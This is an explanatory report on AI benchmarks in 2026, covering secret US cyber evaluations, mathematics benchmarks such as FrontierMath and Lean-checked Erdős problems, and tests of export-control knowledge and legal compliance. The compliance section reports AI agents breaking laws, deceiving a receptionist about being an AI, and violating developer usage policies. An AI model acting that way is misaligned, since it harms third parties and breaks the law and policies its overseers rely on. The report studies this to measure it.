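In June 2026, a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several US agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up their own classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

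Developers of covered models can decline to give the government and selected companies 30 days of early access, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they have no say in whether the NSA benchmarks their models.

The White House said in early August that its voluntary framework for evaluating models had met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. That month the administration reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for the records. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release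 Information on AI Testing Framework*, so the public record doesn't show how good the tests are.

One good reason to keep some test material secret is that publishing working attacks on unpatched software would be dangerous. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train for the test, which is why Irregular withholds the items in *CyScenarioBench*, its benchmark of multi-stage attacks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%, so the benchmark still distinguishes between the two models.

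Neither reason requires hiding the results. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes reports that the administration told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing its findings on leading models. Companies defending their networks would lose an independent source of warning. If the methods are secret, outsiders can't check the test items, as with any private test, and here they also can't challenge a threshold based on those items. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

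The UK institute took a middle course with Zero Energy by publishing a technical report on the number of runs, the costs and the conditions, including the disabled safeguards. Readers can therefore give the perfect score less weight because of the missing security team and the set-up error, but nobody outside the US government can adjust an NSA score in this way.

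## Mathematics benchmarks, from school problems to open problems

Mathematics suits test builders because a program can often check the answers and the supply of harder questions seems endless, from school sums to unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives both as reasons why few subjects test AI reasoning as clearly. Until 2025, builders usually replaced a saturated mathematics test with a harder one of the same kind. But questions with known answers that the best models still could not solve were becoming scarce, and in 2026 builders turned to problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

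### Tests with known answers

Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* starts the history with Google DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset, a 2019 collection of more than 100 million computer-generated school questions. OpenAI's GSM8K followed in 2021, with 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps. In one of them, Ali teaches one class with room for 120 students, and John teaches two classes, each an eighth of that size. The model has to work out that John's classes hold 15 students each, which makes the combined capacity 120 + 30 = 150.

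MATH, also from 2021, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Computer science doctoral students scored about 40% on it. The best models scored about 5% at first and passed 90% in 2024.

The next challenge was the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets six new problems a year for the world's best school students. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six, but people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language. Three of the four took three days in total, far longer than contestants get. In 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five, working from the ordinary text within the time limit. With only six problems, each is worth almost 17 percentage points of the score. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers,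 so success on them didn't necessarily mean that AI could do research.

Epoch AI had by then built FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. At its release in November 2024, models solved less than 2% of the benchmark. A month later, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. Epoch AI took no part in that test, and its own results for OpenAI's models differed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems.

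| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Dataset (2019) | About 35% | Over 90% (2023) |
| GSM8K (2021) | – | 92%, GPT-4 (2023) |
| MATH (2021) | About 5% | 94.8%, o1 (2024) |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (2024) | Under 2% | 87%, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (2025) | Under 10% | 88%, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026); 98%, GPT-6 Astra (later in 2026) |

Only the 2026 scores in the table are still current. The June scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. Tier 4 now has only 43 problems, two of them public, so OpenAI's 98% for GPT-6 Astra corresponds to a single wrong answer and leaves almost no room for improvement.

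Tier 4 was also too small to rank the leading models with much confidence. Fable 5's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 amounts to about five of its 41 private problems, or only about 1.5 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. Fable 5 also did as well on Tier 4 as on the tiers experts had rated easier, so their ratings were a poor guide to how hard the problems were for it.

### A right answer without a proof

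A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model taking the test can reason and run Python code within a limit of a million tokens. Once it has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message. It submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else earns zero.

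No one reads the reasoning, so a model can score the point without being able to prove its answer. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, the Fields medallist Gowers (2026) illustrates this with a childhood discovery. At about 11, Gowers was looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 and 6. Fourth powers reach a constant 24 after four rounds of taking differences, and fifth powers reach 120 after five. Gowers found by experiment that nth powers reach n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

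Suppose a benchmark asked for the constant you eventually reach by listing consecutive tenth powers and repeatedly taking the differences between neighbouring numbers. Anyone who had noticed that squares lead to 2! and cubes to 3! could correctly guess 10! = 3,628,800 without knowing why the pattern holds. Guessing a pattern from small cases is a real mathematical skill, and a model with Python can try far more cases than a person can by hand. But a pattern can fail at a case nobody has checked, so mathematicians also need a proof. A high FrontierMath score is therefore good evidence that a model can find answers to hard problems, but weaker evidence that it can prove those answers correct.

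### Wrong answers in the key, and who could see it

Many of FrontierMath's own answers were wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

These errors change what the older scores mean. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. Skuse reports that the record earlier in 2026 was 50%, by GPT-5.4 Pro, which may have been about three-quarters of the marks actually available. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath, but some of the remaining problems may have seemed unsolvable only because the answer key was wrong.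 The corrections must also account for part of the rise to 87%, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI's role raised another doubt about the scores, because it funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which it could train on. Epoch AI discloses the arrangement on the benchmark's page. Anthropic's Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 without such access. That is reassuring about the test as a whole, but it doesn't show whether access raised OpenAI's own scores.

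Epoch AI changed the arrangement for its next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it developed independently and solely owns. The problems are public, and anyone can buy the programs that check solutions. Epoch AI says that OpenAI is the only buyer so far. OpenAI can't learn any answers from the programs, because nobody knew them when the benchmark was built, but it can check as many attempts as it likes. Other developers have to send their solutions to Epoch AI.

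### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI launched a pilot of Open Problems in January 2026. AI systems had already solved a few open questions, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that it was hard to know how much these successes meant, because some unsolved problems are famous and others are merely neglected. Epoch AI therefore asked mathematicians to propose problems that had resisted serious attempts, and had an editorial board judge how much a solution would matter.

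Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four levels of problem. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two separate teams have worked on it. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area. A "major advance" would get the attention of people across a broad field such as number theory. A "breakthrough" would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

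Each problem has its own verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. This works because some solutions are far easier to check than to find. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows and columns, filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but it could never try all 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

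The need for a verifier restricts the kind of mathematics in the benchmark. Most problems ask for a specific object or an algorithm, and they lean towards combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI acknowledges that very many important questions can't be included, and that AI may be especially good at the kind that can. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* raises a related concern that companies may favour research results that suit automated methods over those that matter more.

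A verifier also usually can't confirm that a problem has no solution. It can check a proposed grid, but not a proof that no such grid exists. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of its problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept. For a set of 50, the size the benchmark reached in July 2026, the highest possible score would probably be between 30 and 45. Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores. It tests each model four times on every problem and retires a problem once anyone has solved it.

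Deciding what counts as an AI success has required a lot of judgement. The first problem AI solved came from the mathematician Will Brian, who had failed to solve it with a colleague in 2019 and several times since. When Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported the solution, Brian planned to write it up for publication. At the end of July, Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. Epoch AI may be right, but if judges re-examine a problem's importance mainly after AI has solved it, the record will understate what AI has done. Epoch AI had tried to avoid this by rating problems cautiously from the start.

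Credit is hard to assign when people and models work together. In August a team solved, with help from AI, a long-standing problem about M₂₃, a group of symmetries. Epoch AI marked it as solved by humans because one of the team had said "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear". In September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but didn't work alone, and relabelled several problems. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories, so relabelling alone raised the number of AI successes.

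The First Proof challenge avoids both the problem of missing answers and the need for verifiers. Eleven mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research. They had already answered the questions, with proofs of about five pages or less, but had not shown the proofs to anyone. Skuse reports that experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did best, solving around half. Because the questions are known to be solvable, a failure is definite evidence about the model. However, ten questions are far too few for a precise score, and the set can't be reused once the proofs are public.

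### Proofs checked in Lean

Most research mathematics takes the form of proofs, which a verifier for Open Problems can't check but Lean can. Lean is a programming language in which each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that it does.

In September 2026 Epoch AI released a benchmark that uses Lean to grade answers. Its problems come from the hundreds posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), of which 652 were still unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose the most interesting and difficult, which gave 68 conjectures for a model to prove or disprove. The conjectures aren't fully independent. Three of them state the three possible values for the smallest number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart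 have the same colour, so proving one would settle the other two.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model has no internet access but can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). When it submits a proof, a program called Comparator checks that the proof establishes the exact conjecture set and uses only permitted assumptions, then runs it through the kernel. These checks stop a model from getting credit for proving an easier statement or assuming what it was supposed to prove.

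People still have to check that the Lean version of each conjecture matches what the mathematician meant. A missing condition could make a famous problem trivial, and the kernel would accept the trivial proof. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an existing public library. Epoch AI used AI to translate the rest, and Bloom checked those translations.

Lean also makes the test harder for reasons that have little to do with mathematical insight. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the written proof could cite a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. A model could have the right idea for one of the 68 and still run out of money while writing the proof in Lean. Epoch AI left Lean out of Open Problems partly for this reason.

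*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures. GPT-6 Astra solved two, a score of 3%, and the other four models solved none. That score alone isn't significantly better than zero. But Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, and it solved the same two problems every time. This makes it much less likely that the result was luck.

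| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

### The proofs of late 2026

AI systems proved or refuted major conjectures in the second half of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest open questions in mathematics. The European Mathematical Society called the solution a milestone in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) and noted that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

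In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs at once, including solutions to many of the 68 Erdős conjectures. On 4 December, one of its internal models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The model constructed spaces that can be stretched and bent into the four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly. Lean has checked the main result. Open Problems had included a problem that amounted to disproving this conjecture.

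These results leave no reasonable doubt that AI can make first-rate discoveries. Before most of them, Epoch AI had described AI's contributions to research as an "existence proof", meaning that they showed such work was possible, which takes only one success regardless of how many failures came before it.

### What kind of measurement this is

Outsiders can't work out how often AI succeeds unless they also know how many problems it failed to solve. Companies choose which results to announce, and Epoch AI wrote in September that they had disclosed little about how they got their best results. If a company released 700 proofs, outsiders couldn't tell from the proofs alone whether the model had made 1,000 attempts or 100,000.

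Epoch AI's extra attempts show how much the cost of a solution depends on whether failures are counted. Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all of its attempts, or over $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. A company that published only the solution to problem 548 could truthfully say that it cost $363. Most of the other 63 conjectures had between two and five attempts, 172 in total, and none succeeded.

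Nobody could have known in advance which five problems would be solved. Bloom had chosen all 68 for their apparent difficulty, yet GPT-6 Astra once solved problem 74 for $47. A problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades may need a very long search that suits a machine, or a connection between two fields that few people know well. It may also be impossible, in which case a model's failure is no evidence of weakness, whereas the items on a normal benchmark are known to have answers.

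Each problem also works as a test only once, because a published solution can contaminate later models' training data. Epoch AI therefore plans to compare models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. Both of GPT-6 Astra's official successes are among them, so every model in the September test would score zero on the remaining 51. Those problems are also likely to be harder than the solved ones, so a future model that scores 3% on them will probably have done something more difficult than GPT-6 Astra did.

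The 17 solutions amount to 25% of the conjectures, compared with an official top score of 3%. Both figures are correct, but the first counts solutions found by anyone with any model and any budget, while the second comes from a single attempt under fixed limits. OpenAI may also have used a stronger model in October than any Epoch AI had tested, which could explain part of the gap.

### The Fields medallists' objections

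Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao published a statement by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, including himself (Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. More than 7,200 people had signed the statement by 16 September.

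In the statement, the medallists object to AI companies' push "to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark". They argue that mathematicians value famous problems mainly as signs of understanding. When a person solved one, the solution usually brought new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. A machine can now produce the solution without this process. In testing terms, the medallists think that solving open problems has lost construct validity as a measure of mathematical progress, even if it is still a good measure of what a model can do.

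They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to cite the earlier work those solutions build on, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. Benchmarks do nothing to discourage this, because a verifier or a Lean kernel accepts a correct solution whether or not it credits the people whose ideas it uses.

Mathematicians also have to absorb the results. The statement says that AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. Scientific American reports that journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Lean can check proofs, but it can't make 1.2 million lines of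 proof easy to understand. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that even people who only want answers need understanding, because without it they can't work out what to ask.

The medallists warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground". Two days earlier, in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Tao wrote more bluntly that good open problems are being "mined in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can prompt a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves.

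### The case for testing on open problems

Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding so that they can solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that their attitude is wrong. For them, an AI solution to a famous problem achieves something mathematicians wanted.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, one of the companies under criticism, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen writes that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is a discovery in its own right. The argument doesn't depend on who employs Nguyen. Open problems test more directly than questions with known answers whether a model can go beyond what people already know. In a reply in the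 same article, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at what those institutions reward.

The Oxford mathematician András Juhász discusses the supply of problems in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he doesn't want to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Gowers' childhood story gives this view some support. Euler had settled the first case Gowers tried to prove, that two cubes can't add up to a third, more than 200 years earlier, but the attempt was still a good education. Solved problems can still teach people, but they are much less useful to doctoral students who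 need a new result, and the medallists' worry is most convincing for those students.

Epoch AI's own benchmarks account for only a small share of the open problems that AI is being used to solve. Open Problems and the Erdős set together contain about 120 problems, far fewer than OpenAI solved in its October release. When AI solves a problem, Epoch AI also tells the mathematicians who proposed it, so that they can help explain the solution. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Litt, who sits on the editorial board of Open Problems, expects the profession to need a radical rethink but argues that its institutions can deepen human understanding as AI advances.

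These replies address the value of solving problems better than they address secrecy. Open Problems relies on working mathematicians to propose questions, and First Proof relies on them to write up unpublished results for a test. If mathematicians stop sharing their best ideas, as Tao fears, benchmark builders will be among the first to run short of problems.

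## Export control as a test subject and as a use of test scores

Export controls are laws that require companies to get a government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They are connected to AI testing in three ways. A tester can check whether a model can answer questions about the rules correctly, such as how to classify a product. A tester can also give a model a job and check whether it follows the rules while doing it. And a government can use test results to decide whether foreigners may use the model itself. A model that classifies a product correctly might still ship it without a licence if a manager told it to, and neither result would show whether the model is too dangerous to export.

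The public evidence on how well AI models know export law consists mainly of an informal trial with a few questions and a study of about 50 research projects. There seems to be no public test of whether AI agents obey export law, and no widely used leaderboard for any export-control task. The claim that AI tests are spreading into new subjects is therefore much weaker for export control than for hacking or mathematics.

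### The US rules and their codes

The United States has two main sets of export rules. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips are an example. The State Department regulates military items such as missile systems, under stricter rules.

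BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) made up of a digit, a letter and three more digits. The International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)* gives the example of 0A979, the code for police helmets and shields. Most products under the Commerce Department's rules aren't on the list and have the catch-all label EAR99. Exporters can usually ship these without a licence, but they may need one for an embargoed destination or a prohibited buyer or intended use.

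### Classifying a laser sight

Suppose a company wants to export a green laser sight that clamps under the barrel of a pistol and shines a dot onto the target. The datasheet gives its wavelength as 520 nanometres (nm), along with its weight, battery life and other details.

The company first has to check the State Department's rules, which cover some laser aiming systems. If they don't cover this one, the company then checks eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online copy of the catalogue. Firearms and related products are in category 0, and equipment and parts are in group A. Firearm sights are listed under entry 0A504, which has several lettered paragraphs.

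Paragraph c covers reflex or "red dot" sights, which show the shooter a dot in a lens and don't shine anything at the target. It therefore doesn't fit this laser sight, though both devices produce a dot. Paragraph f covers laser aiming devices with wavelengths above 400 nm and up to 710 nm, so the sight's 520 nm beam is within range. The device must also be "specially designed" for use on firearms, a phrase that is legally defined elsewhere in the regulations. If the sight meets that definition, its classification is 0A504.f.

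Small changes to the product would change the answer.

| Product | Classification |
|---|---|
| Green laser sight, 520 nm, clamps under the barrel | 0A504.f |
| Sight that shows a red dot in a lens | 0A504.c |
| Laser that goes inside the barrel to help align the gun's sights | Not 0A504.f, because a note excludes it |
| Infrared laser sight, 850 nm | Not 0A504.f; the company must look again at the military rules |
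| Scope mount sold on its own | EAR99, under a note to a different entry |

A benchmark could include all five as separate items, because a model that recognised only the general type of product would give them all the same code. The grader would have to check the final letter too, or it would accept answers that lead to the wrong licence requirements. Crime-control restrictions cover all of 0A504, but restrictions based on an inter-American firearms convention cover paragraph c and not paragraph f.

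### A trial of Claude Opus 4.8

Staff at the US Bureau of Industry and Security routinely classify products. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, by a research organisation called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that automating this work could speed up export licensing. Exporters complained of growing delays in an April 2026 survey. The institute gave a few example questions to Claude Opus 4.8, whose only tool let it look up federal regulations.

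The results were promising. Opus 4.8 combined the control list with definitions from elsewhere in the regulations and converted units accurately. It recognised an Nvidia AI board from a picture alone. It also identified a chip-making machine from the Dutch company ASML by name, even though the researcher had mistyped the model number. But both products are well known, so the model may have remembered them, which would be little help with an obscure machine part.

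The model also relied on hints, such as figures in one question that matched the thresholds in a particular entry. A question about the laser sight that gave the wavelength as "between 400 and 710 nm" would almost give away the answer, while a datasheet that said 520 nm would not. The institute therefore recommends building a benchmark from manufacturers' datasheets and letters about the intended use, with plenty of irrelevant information. It also recommends including unusual products, because BIS staff already know how to classify the common ones.

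Unusual products would also make it harder to score well by giving the same answer every time. Most products under these rules are EAR99, so a model that always answered "EAR99" could do well on a representative sample without knowing anything about the list.

The trial produced no accuracy score, and a few questions could not have shown that a model was reliable enough. The institute says the acceptable number of errors is zero, and that checking a classification takes a person as much effort as making one. It concludes that a model would have to be at least as reliable as a licensing officer to save any work. That requirement is probably too strict for easy cases, since an officer who is pointed to paragraph f can quickly check the laser's wavelength. For an unusual product, the officer also has to check that no other entry fits better, which means repeating much of the search.

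Even a perfect score on a small test would leave a lot of doubt about a model's accuracy. A model would have to classify about 300 independent items without a mistake before a tester could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%. BIS would also need to test its own officers on the same items, because they presumably make errors too.

### Screening research projects in Britain

The largest study of AI and export control, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, 2025), asked the simpler question of whether a research project should be subject to export control. The team collected 50 descriptions of UK research projects and used the decisions of a University of Liverpool compliance officer as the answer key. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both far behind today's frontier models.

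With five differently worded prompts, GPT-4o averaged 73.5% and Llama 3.3 averaged 70.2%. Giving the models the UK's list of controlled items barely changed the scores, which were 73.0% and 71.6%. A final prompt led them through the steps the university uses, such as checking whether anything would leave the UK and whether an exemption applies. This raised the scores to 86.0% and 83.7%.

The study produced more than 1,400 outputs, but all from the same few projects. The published percentages fit a total of 43 projects, probably because the team set aside seven that the officer found ambiguous. Only 15 or 16 of the 43 were subject to control, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 64%. With the final prompt, the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was one project.

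The gain from the final prompt is less certain than it looks. For GPT-4o, it is about five more correct answers. The team used the officer's feedback on earlier answers to improve the prompt, then scored it on the same projects, so new projects would be a fairer test. The prompt and the answer key also came from the same university, so part of the gain may come from matching that university's procedures.

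Accuracy also gives equal weight to missed controlled projects and false alarms. Judging from the published figures, GPT-4o missed two of the 16 controlled projects and raised four false alarms, while Llama 3.3 missed one and raised six. A false alarm takes some of an officer's time, but a missed project could lead the university to break the law. A university might therefore prefer Llama 3.3 despite its lower accuracy.

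Alotaibi and colleagues also looked for bias by changing the partners on a project that both models had cleared. When they added King Saud University in Saudi Arabia, both models classified the project as subject to controls. Adding the University of Amsterdam changed nothing. Destination can be a legitimate reason to require a licence, so the changed answer isn't necessarily wrong. But in their explanations, the models also reclassified the technology, which had not changed, as dual-use. This is better evidence of bias, though it comes from a single project.

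On ambiguous projects, GPT-4o's average reported confidence was between 82% and 92%. This looks like overconfidence, since the officer had found no clear answer to these cases. Alotaibi and colleagues instead regard the consistency as a sign of good calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

### A larger test of tariff codes

Classifying imports for tariffs is a similar task with far more public data. Every product entering the United States needs a ten-digit tariff code, which customs officers use to work out the duty. The first six digits are the same worldwide, and the last four are specific to the country. US customs publishes its rulings on disputed or unclear cases. In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) turned 18,731 of these rulings into a dataset. They trained a version of Llama 3.3, also called ATLAS, on most of them and kept 200 for the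 final test.

| Model | All ten digits correct | First six digits correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| ATLAS | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 25.0% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 26.5% |

ATLAS's 15-point lead over GPT-5 on the full code is more than three standard errors, but its 2-point lead on the first six digits could easily be due to chance. When each model got the first six digits right, ATLAS completed the code correctly 70% of the time and GPT-5 45%. The extra training therefore seems to have helped mainly with the American part of the code.

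These scores probably understate how useful the models could be with access to the tariff schedule, which a human classifier would have open. Yuvraj and Devarakonda suggest testing lookup in future. The test may be easier than real work in one respect, though. GPT-4o mini wrote the product descriptions after seeing each ruling and its correct code, so it could have picked out the details that decided the case. The export-control trial had a similar problem, because the question supplied the thresholds.

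A good score on the tariff benchmark would not show that a model could assign ECCNs, because a tariff code determines the duty on a product such as a laser sight, while an ECCN helps determine whether the product needs an export licence. The tariff benchmark is useful mainly as a template for an export-control one.

### Answers that are disputed or out of date

An export-control benchmark would be harder to build because official answers are harder to get. The government treats export licence information as sensitive, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An outside builder would therefore have to commission answers from lawyers or work with BIS, and secrecy would make it hard for others to check those answers.

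The correct answer can also change. In January 2025, a US government rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights, or learned numerical settings, of some closed AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The next administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main requirements took effect (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). A question about how to classify those weights would therefore have had different answers in February and June.

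Each test question needs a date, and the model needs the rules in force on that date. Otherwise, a model can lose marks for an answer that was correct under the old law. Some classifications also depend on a product's regulatory history, even when the model has the current text. For example, paragraph i of 0A504 covers certain riflescopes only if they were outside the Commerce Department's rules on 8 March 2020, which nobody could tell from the product's description.

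Other questions have no settled answer. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using two AI models hosted by Anthropic. A benchmark writer who had marked "no licence needed" as correct in May would have had to reconsider that answer a month later. On such questions, the grader could give credit for explaining the dispute instead of requiring a yes or no.

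### Whether models obey the law

A model that knows export law may still break it, though the nearest evidence comes from tests on other laws. The Aithos Foundation's *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) describes LARA, a test based on the European Union's AI Act and its privacy law, the GDPR. LARA puts a model in a simulated business where it can send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. In one of its ten scenarios, an executive asks the model to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. A panel of AI judges decides whether the model took a prohibited action, and the foundation corrected the judges' errors with help from a compliance lawyer.

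Eighteen models obeyed the law in 14% to 56% of runs. The foundation then repeated the test, but told the models which jurisdiction they were in, instructed them to follow the law, and gave them the text of the law with examples of the violations to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%. The best model reached about 70%, and no open-weight model exceeded 39%.

A reader objected that these agents weren't breaking the law on their own initiative, because the business had told them to do something illegal while also telling them to obey the law. Another reader replied that such a conflict could easily happen if a company's legal department wrote the general instructions and its marketing department assigned the task. Both points are fair. The scores measure how models handle conflicting instructions, but not how often they would break the law during ordinary work.

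*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Müller and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing ordinary work. The team gave seven models harmless-looking requests that could be carried out lawfully or unlawfully, and a program checked the models' actions against a list based on EU law. The models acted lawfully between 38% and 55% of the time, and giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the relevant legal text made little difference. The team expanded 60 human-written requests into 600 variations, which lowered their quality. In the worst category, models used the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials, and the team discarded the rest. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the result makes it unlikely that conflicting instructions are the only reason agents break the law.

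### Why better models may not be more obedient

Tests of whether a model obeys the law measure what it tends to do rather than what it can do, so scores can stay low as capability rises. If training has mainly rewarded a model for completing tasks, greater skill may just make it better at completing illegal ones. A weak model may even appear more law-abiding if it tries and fails to carry out an illegal request and the grader checks only whether the violation happened.

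Lichkovski and colleagues found that the versions of Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters acted lawfully 53%, 38% and 45% of the time, respectively. Three models from one family are too few to establish a general pattern, but these results show no sign that size alone makes a model more likely to act lawfully.

Developers can also change a model's propensity without making it more capable. The Aithos Foundation had AI judges check whether models broke their own developers' usage policies in the LARA scenarios. The judges found violations in 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and 79% for Grok 4.3. Many of the policies are vague and the foundation had no reliable way to check these judgements, but the gap is too large for a few mistakes to explain. This suggests that low obedience scores are not inevitable with current technology.

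Question-and-answer tests of legal compliance have a different weakness, which is that a high score shows only that a model can recognise a legal risk in writing. The model might still ignore that risk when acting as an agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, wrote more than 4,400 such questions based on Chinese and EU law about AI, covering discrimination, fairness, privacy and values. They give 60% of the marks for including the required points and 40% for avoiding prohibited ones, so an empty answer would score 40%.

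In a simple export-control version of LARA, a model might run the sales desk of the company that makes the laser sight. Its manager tells it to ship an order today, but the company's records show that the licence hasn't arrived. A program would check whether the model books the shipment. The test should include the same order with a valid licence, so that a model that refuses every shipment doesn't get a perfect score.

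### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

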